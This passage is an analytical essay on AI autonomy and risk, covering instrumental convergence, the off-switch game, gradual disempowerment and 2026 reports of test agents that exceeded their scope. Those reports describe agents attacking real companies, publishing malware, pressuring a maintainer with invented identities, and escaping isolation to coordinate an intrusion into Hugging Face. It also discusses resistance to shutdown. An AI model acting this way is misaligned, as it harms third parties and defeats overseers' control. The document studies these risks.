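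Designers may get better at predicting such results. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how to predict what an agent will do in new surroundings from the way it was trained. The researchers trained agents in more than 100 ways, including in several stages, as companies train language models, and tested each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. The agents were not language models, so the findings may not carry over to those systems. But if such predictions became reliable, designers could choose a training method for the goal it would produce, and the sceptic's second premise would become truer of trained systems than it is now.

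### Goals nobody intended and goals a system chose

The fact that people did not set a learned goal does not mean that the machine chose it. In the table, the surgeon and the mercenary have made a choice that neither machine has made.

| | The system did not choose the goal | The system chose the goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone else intended it** | A rover's goal of reaching a rock | A surgeon's commitment to the patients her hospital assigns |
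| **Nobody else intended it** | The CoinRun agent's goal of running to the right | The former mercenary's work for peace |

Shah and colleagues explain that when two goals fit the training equally well, which one a system learns depends on the built-in tendencies of the learning method and on chance, including the random numbers a network starts with. The CoinRun agent did not choose the end of the level by comparing it with the coin. Their definition of goal misgeneralisation requires only that a system's behaviour fit an unintended goal and not the intended one, and that the system be capable of achieving the intended one. They say a system can meet this definition without having any inner representation of a goal or any "desire" to pursue it.

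Learned goals weaken the sceptic's argument because they show that people do not set everything that directs a trained machine's behaviour. But they do not prove that the machine is autonomous. A goal that came from an accident of training is no more self-given than one that came from an operator, and Kant would have called both heteronomous.

Choosing a goal would require at least the ability to consider an alternative and to give up the present goal for a reason. Software already does this with derived goals, as when a rover abandons one route for another. Language models can also discuss their larger aims and produce arguments against them, which no CoinRun agent could do. But talking about a goal is weak evidence of being able to change it. Dropping a goal whenever a user objects is also weak evidence, because a system that did so would be easy for anyone to control. A better test would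 give a model good and bad reasons for abandoning a goal, without retraining it, and see whether only the good reasons made a difference.

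## Which kinds of independence matter for AI risk

If machines don't choose their own goals, their autonomy may seem to pose little danger. The philosopher Alva Noë came close to this view in NHPR's *Is The Concern Artificial Intelligence — Or Autonomy?*, a 2017 column for American public radio. He wrote that even the smartest computers are our tools and that "their intentions are our intentions". A self-driving car that avoids an obstacle is doing what engineers designed it to do, whereas even the most primitive organism seems to have interests of its own, such as food and survival. Noë was commenting on an interview with Dennett, who thought people were more likely to become too dependent on machines than to be ruled by autonomous ones.

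People who warn about autonomous AI usually mean a weaker kind of autonomy that doesn't require a machine to have interests. Noë may be right that computers have none, but a machine can still carry out its makers' intentions badly, as Mars Polar Lander probably did, or carry out the intentions of thieves.

### Five meanings of "autonomy" in safety debates

| Meaning | Example with a coding agent | Risk argument that uses it |
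|---|---|---|
| Long unattended work | It runs all night with nobody watching | Accidents: errors build up before anyone notices them |
| Wide permissions | It can read email, spend money and run any program | Accidents and hijacking: a single failure does more damage |
| Choice of means | Its operator asks for a repair and leaves the method open | Harmful shortcuts: it picks a method nobody thought to forbid |
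| Departure from instructions | It edits the tests after its operator told it not to | Misalignment: it pursues something other than what people asked for |
| Resistance to correction | It stops its operator from shutting it down or retraining it | Loss of control: people can't undo a mistake |

Operators decide how long an agent runs unattended and set its authorised scope, meaning the actions, systems and resources it may use. Neither decision depends on the agent's goals. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent with access to someone's bank account to buy things for them. Such an agent could also empty the account, by mistake or because an attacker had taken control of the agent.

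An agent is useful largely because it can choose the means, since specifying every step could take an operator as much work as doing the job. Departing from instructions is a different kind of independence. An agent may do this because it misunderstood them, because it learned a goal that differs from the assigned one, or because someone hid a new instruction in a web page that it reads.

Resistance to correction makes the other problems worse, because people can often limit the damage if they can stop the agent. It doesn't follow from any of them, though. An agent given a week's work and access to a whole company's systems may stop as soon as its operator asks, while a badly written script may keep running after a stop command even though it has no goal. Some researchers think capable agents would have a reason to resist correction, whatever goal people gave them.

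### The argument from instrumental goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that an AI system with a harmless goal could still behave harmfully. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In 2012 Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals help an agent achieve almost any final goal, so many different intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

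The computer scientist Stuart Russell's example is a robot that fetches coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, so it has a reason to keep running even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival. The full argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People will build AI agents that pursue goals competently, choosing actions by their expected results.
2. For most goals, it helps to keep running, to keep the goal unchanged and to gain resources.
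3. So a competent agent will tend to do these things unless its design or its other goals prevent it.
4. Designers can't be confident, before they deploy an agent, that they have prevented it.
5. If the agent is capable enough, people may then be unable to correct it and may permanently lose control of their future.
6. So building such agents carries a risk of catastrophe.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, divides the fourth step into two claims. The first is that intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, so a very capable system won't necessarily care about human welfare. The second is that it is hard to give an agent the right values and to know whether it has them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds, in his version of the argument, that there will be strong incentives to build such agents and that a misaligned one may still look attractive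 to deploy.

Nothing in these steps requires free will, consciousness or values that the machine chose for itself. A chess program that has learned only from wins and losses still protects its queen, because losing the queen makes winning less likely. It doesn't have to enjoy having a queen or to have chosen winning as its goal. The coffee robot could be deterministic, with a goal assigned by its owner, and it would have the same reason to stay switched on. Kant would call such a robot heteronomous because its goal came from someone else, but it would be just as hard to switch off.

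The argument requires more than ordinary automation. Perseverance's path planner compares routes over the next six metres, and shutdown is not one of the outcomes it evaluates. A machine has a reason to prevent a shutdown only if it can predict that the shutdown would affect its goal and can take some action that makes the shutdown less likely. It must then be skilled enough to succeed, and the people who would correct it must fail to do so.

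### How well the argument stands up

Power can be useful to an agent that would never do anything terrible to get it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Even people who pursue power rarely want to rule the world. To reach the fifth step, defenders of the argument must show that many AI agents would seek power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. Thorstad thinks they have shown only that power would be useful.

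A defender of the argument can reply that Thorstad leaves the bank alone because of his other values, and that the fourth step is that designers may be unable to reliably give a machine such values. Even if most agents had them, a single very capable agent without them might do enough harm to cause a catastrophe. This reply is somewhat persuasive, but it makes the argument depend much more on how training turns out than on the general usefulness of power.

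Thorstad is fairly optimistic about training. Russell imagined people telling a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and the system giving everyone tumours so that it can run more medical trials. When Thorstad put this plan to the language model GPT-4o, its response was a refusal, on the grounds that its aim would be to save lives and not to cause unnecessary harm. He infers that systems trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge are less likely to misinterpret a badly worded goal than the simple game-playing agents that researchers usually cite, such as the one that collected keys it couldn't use.

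The refusal is good evidence that the model understood the objection, but weaker evidence about what it would do during a long task, because an agent can explain a rule correctly and still break it. Designers can punish rule-breaking in training, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that this may backfire. Seeking power often leads to results that people reward, so punishing the cases designers catch could teach a system to seek power discreetly or where nobody is looking.

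Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents tend to seek power. Thorstad examines the best-known result, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They model the world as a set of states, each with a reward, and define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\* is the total reward an agent can collect by acting as well as possible from that state onwards. *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in that state now, which Turner and colleagues subtract because power concerns the future. γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards, and E is an average over the rewards the agent might have. They prove that states with more options have at least as much power as states with fewer, for most ways of assigning the rewards.

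Suppose an agent can shut down permanently, or carry on and then settle in either of two rooms. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these three end states in six ways. Shutting down gets the highest reward in only two of them. In the other four, the agent does better by carrying on.

Thorstad objects that the result depends on how one counts states. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless ones, called Dreamland, where an agent can do things such as count sheep but can never leave. With three states in Dreamland and two rooms outside it, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in three fifths of the possible assignments of rewards to states. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to count sheep forever. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would see that the dream states are all much alike, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents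 will do.

He also denies that an agent's values are like a random draw. He values helping an old lady across the street and would hate to rob her. Someone could write down the opposite values, but that doesn't make it luck that he lacks them. Training isn't a random draw either, although chance somewhat influences which goal a system learns.

Tarsney uses a more general model and takes a middle position. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful whatever an agent wants, but proves that we often can't tell which option gives more power without knowing the agent's goals. For example, whether a laboratory or a newspaper would give an agent more power depends on what it wants to do. The claim is more useful for predicting behaviour when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which would help with almost any goal.

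Thorstad claims to have shown only that the argument's leading defences fail, not that AI agents won't seek power. Tarsney is unsure how much weight to give the argument, because aligning such agents may not be very hard. The argument is therefore a good reason to test whether agents accept correction, but it can't be used to estimate how many will refuse.

### The off-switch game

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing considered keeping machines in a subservient position by "turning off the power at strategic moments". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine would have a reason to let a person switch it off. In their model, a robot considering an action has three choices. It can act at once and bypass the person, it can switch itself off, or it can defer, which means announcing the action and waiting while the person decides whether to press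 the off switch. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but doesn't know exactly what that is.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The person knows which is true.

| Robot's choice | If the action is worth +10 | If the action is worth −20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
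| Defer to the person | +10, because the person allows it | 0, because the person stops it | +6 |

Acting yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, while deferring yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the robot's incentive to defer by comparing deferring with the next best choice. Here the next best choice is switching itself off, which yields 0, so the incentive is 6. They prove that if the person always chooses correctly, the incentive is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. This is because deferring lets the robot benefit from information that only the person has.

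A robot that is certain of an action's value gains nothing by deferring to a person who can switch it off. If it is sure the action is worth +10, acting and deferring both yield 10. If it is sure the action is worth −20, switching itself off and deferring both yield 0. If there is any chance that the person will make a mistake, a robot that is sure of +10 expects to lose by deferring. With a one in ten chance that the person wrongly switches it off, deferring is worth only 9. A robot that is certain but wrong is dangerous because it would treat a justified attempt to stop it as the person's error.

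The result depends heavily on the person's judgement. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, deferring in the original example yields 6 − 14*e*, which is the best choice if the person is wrong less than about 43 percent of the time. If the robot is more confident, with a 90 percent chance of +10 and a 10 percent chance of −20, acting at once yields 7 and deferring yields 9 − 11*e*, so the robot should bypass anyone who is wrong more than about 18 percent of the time.

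Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't offer the child an off switch. That is sensible for a toddler, but it means the machine's willingness to accept correction depends on its own estimate of how competent people are. A machine that underestimated its operator would have the same reason to bypass an adult who was right.

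The model is also limited to one person, whereas the people affected by an AI system often want different things. In addition, that person's decision is the robot's only source of information about the action's value. If the robot had another source, it might do better to disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself. Designers can't solve the problem by making a machine as uncertain as possible, because it would do less useful work, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose between.

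The largest assumption is about the robot's goal. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists the principles behind such models: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. A designer who could reliably build these principles into a machine would already have solved much of the alignment problem. The game shows that a machine can pursue a goal competently and still have a reason to accept correction, so intelligence does not inevitably lead to resistance. It leaves open whether present training methods produce such a machine.

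### Risks from machines that do what people ask

Some of the most serious risks come from AI systems that do what they are told. If someone asks for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, a system that follows instructions perfectly is more dangerous than one that refuses. The risk of misuse depends on how capable the system is and who can use it. The risk is greater when the system can work unattended for long periods, because one person can then carry out a project that used to require a team, some of whom might have refused to take part.

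Hijacking is a mixed case. Mitchell and colleagues describe an attacker instructing someone else's agent to send out confidential information. The agent departs from its operator's instructions only because it follows the attacker's. It needs no goal of its own, and the damage depends mostly on its permissions.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their future even if no AI system ever sought power. It observes that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Labour has received about 60 percent of American national income for more than a century, and consumers, most of whom earn their money by working, account for about 70 percent of spending. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army, and soldiers can refuse an order to fire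 on a crowd.

Suppose AI systems become better and cheaper than people at almost all of this work. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will be slower than its rivals and lose business to them. A government that relies on human officials and soldiers may fall behind other governments. Both therefore have good reason to delegate more to AI, even if their leaders would prefer that nobody did. As they delegate, workers lose the leverage that strikes gave them, consumers have less money to spend, and governments have less need to keep their citizens productive or content.

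People would still have votes and laws, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these would be enough. Companies that profit from AI can use the money to influence policy, as tobacco companies did for decades. If a government taxes AI profits and distributes the money, citizens come to depend on the government, which no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens because they don't need their taxes. In a mild version of the outcome, people are rich but have little say in what happens. In a severe one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, leaving them unable to meet their basic needs.

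In this scenario every machine may do exactly what its operator asks. The operators could switch their systems off, but any company that did so would lose customers to one that didn't. Correction fails because of competition between people, so a machine that passes every test in the off-switch game would not prevent that failure. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, involving many AI systems and caused by no single event. This scenario resembles the dependence that Dennett worried about.

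The argument is weakest in assuming that AI will replace people in nearly every role. Labour kept its share of income through a century of automation, which suggests that people find new work when machines take over their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left the more complex ones to people, while AI may do those as well. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalls while companies still need many people, those people keep their bargaining power.

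Norway weakens the comparison with oil states, because it has earned a great deal from oil and is still a democracy. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still needs its citizens to work, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state can do without them. No country has reached that point, so the argument is plausible but hard to check before it is too late to do much about the problem.

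### Proposals to limit agents' independence

Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, oppose building fully autonomous AI systems. They rank AI systems on five levels by how much control people have given up. At the first level, a model produces text that has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, it chooses between paths that programmers wrote. At the third, it decides how to use a software tool, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

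"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" assesses the benefits that companies and researchers promise from AI agents against 14 values, including privacy, safety and accuracy. It finds that more autonomy brings both benefits and risks for some values, such as efficiency, but that the risks to privacy, safety and security grow as people give up control. It also cites a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way and people averted disaster by checking other warning systems. It recommends building semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control.

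"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" defines fully autonomous agents as "systems capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". But its table of levels mentions only writing and running code, which coding agents now do routinely. A coding agent on a computer with no network connection would be at the top level, although it could do less harm than a lower-level agent with access to a bank account. The paper's recommendation makes more sense if it is about the constraints, meaning that no agent should be able to exceed its authorised scope or override the people who set it. On that reading, developers must avoid resistance to correction, and writing code matters because it may give an agent the means to resist.

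In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose building powerful systems that don't pursue goals in the world. Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that generates theories to explain the available data and another that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. To keep a prediction from influencing events, as an election forecast might, they suggest asking the system to predict a world in which it doesn't exist.

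They expect some developers to build agents anyway, so they also suggest ways to make agents safer. Developers can restrict an agent to one field of knowledge, limit the actions it can take, or make it plan only a short way ahead. The Scientist AI could act as a guardrail that estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the probability is above a threshold, which people would still have to choose.

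Because a Scientist AI has no goal in the world, it would have no reason to stay switched on, so the argument from instrumental goals wouldn't apply to it. Whether anyone can build one is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues worry that training could produce a hidden agent, and much of their plan aims to prevent this. A Scientist AI could also still be misused, since someone with bad intentions could ask it a question and act on the answer themselves.

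Bengio and colleagues and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) both think that caution should come first. Bengio and colleagues argue that when a possible harm is extreme and nobody knows how likely it is, people should assess it carefully before taking the risk. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without being anything like a separate species. They reject treating AI as a highly autonomous entity that may become superintelligent. As the Substack writer oliviahelens summarises their policy advice in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, governments should try to reduce uncertainty and make society resilient to failures, because drastic measures against a superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal.

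In *ai is not normal technology*, a version of the essay posted on the forum LessWrong, the same writer objects that gradual effects don't make a technology normal. That seems right, and *Gradual Disempowerment* describes effects that are both gradual and disastrous. But the writer thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct anyway, because a country facing an abnormal technology must not slow down its own defences.

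The three proposals conflict less than their titles suggest. A company can both make its systems resilient to failure and refuse to deploy an agent it can't stop. The main disagreement is about how much useful work to give up to avoid a danger whose probability nobody knows. Someone who finds the argument from instrumental goals convincing will give up a lot of that work, while someone who agrees with Thorstad will first want evidence from actual agents.

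These limits on agents would do little to prevent gradual disempowerment. A minister who always follows a Scientist AI's advice has handed decisions over to the system, even though it never acts. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want to measure human influence directly, for example by tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision.

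## How independently AI agents work and when they exceed their instructions

By late 2026, the argument from instrumental goals could be checked against a good deal of evidence from actual agents. Companies and outside evaluators publish figures on how hard a task an agent can finish, how long people leave agents running and how much research the agents do. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute also reported that agents they were testing had taken action against real people and organisations. This section begins with the figures because they are easy to misread in ways that make agents look more independent than they are.

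### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models independently of their developers, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task as quickly as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an agent attempt each task six times. It fits a curve *P*(*t*) to the results on more than a hundred tasks, where *P*(*t*) is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t*. The probability falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of *t* at which *P*(*t*) = 0.5, and the 80% horizon, which is shorter,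 is the value at which *P*(*t*) = 0.8.

A time horizon therefore measures task difficulty in human hours. METR says it is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need half an hour or less for a task that takes a person two hours. AI companies don't always make this distinction clear. In its June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that METR had found that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours, but METR's figure was for tasks that would take a person that long.

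METR's first paper put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. METR later measured around 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, and in May 2026 it added Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. The Mythos figure isn't strictly comparable with the others because METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026. METR also now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure is a lower limit. The first paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, but that was before METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026.

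The tasks also differ from most jobs. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. The human times come from people with no background in the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. An experienced colleague might need much less. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their results drop substantially when someone judges the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic check.

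A model's 50% horizon describes its average success on tasks of that length, and its success on individual tasks can vary widely. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An operator who doesn't know which group a job belongs to has a good reason to check the result.

In Bradshaw and colleagues' terms, a time horizon measures self-sufficiency on a certain kind of task, not self-directedness. METR's agents work without help because the evaluators set up the test that way. A company using the same model may require it to ask permission before every step.

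### Levels that go by the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by what the user still has to do, which METR leaves out.

| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs every action and the agent acts on command |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do the work, and the user can edit it or take over at any point |
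| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or an action needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | The agent plans and does everything; the user can read its logs and switch it off |

Feng and colleagues use "operator" only for the first role, though whoever gives an agent its task is its operator in the ordinary sense at every level. They place the coding agent Devin at level 4. Their examples of level 5 are Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which automates research. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, repeats these levels but states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. The two papers can both be right only if "fully autonomous" means more than having a user who just watches.

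An agent's level depends on how much the user may intervene, so an agent that is bad at its job can still reach level 5. The scale therefore complements METR's, on which an agent scores higher only by succeeding at harder tasks. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risks of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

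Level 4 has the same weakness that the Patriot crews encountered. A user who is asked for approval only occasionally may give it without looking, and Feng and colleagues list "meaningless approvals" among the unsolved design problems. The level's name can also mislead, because an "approver" supervises less closely than someone using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on its default settings, which require the user to approve each action.

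Researchers can also estimate an agent's autonomy without running it. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the code that connects a model to its tools and governs when it must stop. This is cheaper and safer than a live test. An operator can learn from the score what the agent would be free to do, but has to watch the agent work to learn how it would use that freedom.

### How long people let agents run

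Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the largest published study of agents at work, measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted. Half of these turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, and then fell somewhat.

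Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Part of its evidence is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly, without jumps when a better model came out, which reasonably suggests that users' habits were changing as well as the software. Anthropic also contrasts its longest turns, which had reached about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could handle tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while warning that the two are not directly comparable. This contrast is weaker evidence than it appears, because an agent working seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes. Some of those turns may therefore have used all the ability that METR measured.

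As users gained experience, they let the agent act without asking more often, from about 20 percent of sessions among those with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newcomers. The two findings are consistent, because someone who approves every action has little to interrupt. On Sheridan's scale, experienced users have moved from approval towards veto. At best, they watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong, but the figures don't measure how many are watching during the turns they don't interrupt.

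Claude Code also stops on its own initiative. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. About a third of the time it stopped, it was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Anthropic concedes that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

Anthropic could examine only single actions, not whole sessions, for agents that other companies build on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 73 percent of nearly a million actions, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. People were involved less often in complex work (67 percent), where mistakes are harder to spot, than in simple work (87 percent). Claude classified the actions and tended to report human involvement where there was none, so the true shares with human involvement are probably lower. About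 half of the actions were in software engineering, where a user can run the code to see whether it works. Lawyers and doctors have no such quick test and might be slower to hand work over to agents.

Anthropic argues from these results that regulators should focus on whether someone can monitor an agent and intervene, rather than require people to approve every action. Anthropic sells agents and so has an interest in that conclusion, but it is a fair reading of the evidence on approvals as long as someone is actually monitoring. The study also describes autonomy as something the model, the user and the product create together, which is close to what Suchman and Weber say about drones.

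### What companies mean by AI-led research

AI companies make their boldest claims about their own research. In "When AI builds itself", Anthropic compares Claude's progress with an employee's career. A junior employee carries out a task someone else has specified, such as repairing a button. A more experienced one receives a goal and designs the approach, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. Anthropic reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its products and systems. That figure is consistent with any of these stages, because people may have specified what all of that code should do.

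In September 2026 Anthropic published a figure that bears more directly on who decides. It said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, measured in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, but that Claude was not fully autonomous on any subset of the work measured. Both statements can be true because "leads" describes work that Claude does under human supervision. On the career ladder this is probably the middle stage, where somebody else has chosen the goal. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the rise from February to August is more informative than the exact percentage, and even the rise is reliable only if the models applied the same standard throughout.

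AI leads a quarter of the work at Anthropic, but the resulting speedup can't be calculated from that share. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not say that its speed had doubled. One reason is that people have to read what the agents write. The Decoder reported that human code review had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

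METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, criticises how Anthropic argues about such risks. It points out how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from staff surveys of the kind Anthropic relied on, and adds that AI could speed up AI research substantially before it automates all of it. If so, the statement that Claude is not fully autonomous is less reassuring than it sounds, because anyone waiting for a system that needs no people would notice the acceleration too late.

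On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In over half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human intervened at least once.

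That last figure covers only tasks the agents completed, so it leaves out those that failed with or without help. An intervention might be anything from correcting a file name to an afternoon of explanation. Over half of the completed tasks needed human help, but many of the rest, each equivalent to at least half a working day, were done without any. OpenAI used another AI system to judge the outcomes and left out the uncertain ones.

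OpenAI reports that its research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. One researcher may run several agents at once, and an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end counts as a full workday. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to release a system.

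OpenAI aims to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. That would be a larger step than making the intern faster. OpenAI would still assign the overall goal, such as better models, but the system would choose which questions to work on.

### Anthropic's tests and three real organisations

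All the 2026 incidents described below happened during tests of hacking ability. Evaluators run these tests to find out, before a model is released, what it could do for a criminal. They typically tell an agent to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, and they switch off some of the filters that normally block such work.

After OpenAI disclosed an intrusion in July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six runs had led to break-ins at three organisations, the earliest in April. The task in each was to find a flag on a fictional company's network. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and its instructions set no limits on where it could look. The machines did have internet access,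 because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the test environment.

Three models behaved differently when the evidence began to suggest that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one, and obtained credentials and several hundred rows of data. In all four runs its written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real. It carried on in every one.
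- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. Its reasoning had noted early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then settled on the view that everything was simulated and never went back to the question.
- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, concluded later in the run that the target was real, and stopped.

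Anthropic calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, and says it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. This seems right for most of the actions. An agent told to attack everything it finds in a simulation, and wrongly told that it is in one, is following its instructions. The explanation fits the Opus runs less well, since the model continued after recognizing the mistake. Anthropic also admits that Mythos 5 went to lengths at which a human participant would probably have realized that the exercise had become real. Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that the newest model stopped, but acknowledges that three incidents with three different tasks are not a comparison of models.

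### The British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, deliberately gave its agents internet access. They needed it to download tools, and AISI wanted to test what they could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models, each assigned a challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, an agent acted on the live internet outside the scope of the test, for a total of 19 such actions.

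In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to accept the code. Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused what it had left behind. AISI found no resulting harm outside the tests. It credits human review and good security practice, but adds that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant because there was no technical barrier.

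Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, about one in five, and in one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. These proportions aren't reliable estimates of how often the models act this way in general, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and runs in which agents build on each other's work are not independent.

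AISI acknowledges that it made mistakes. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought this necessary for models with safety training. In a number of runs, an error in the instructions wrongly suggested that the agent could not solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. AISI had also not set up monitoring during the test. But it adds that the faulty instructions do "not fully explain the behaviours", since some agents went outside the scope even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

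### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI, by contrast, had meant to isolate its agents. In July 2026 it was running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in practice software and retrieve a flag. The agents could install software packages through an internal service, but they had no permission to use the internet, contact one another or access anyone else's systems.

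According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around their isolation, shared what they had learned and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models and data. They obtained some private data there and later gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI describes these as dangerous actions "that no human directed".

METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the agents' conduct. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for these experiments, so most never took part,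 though many of them may not have found the board.

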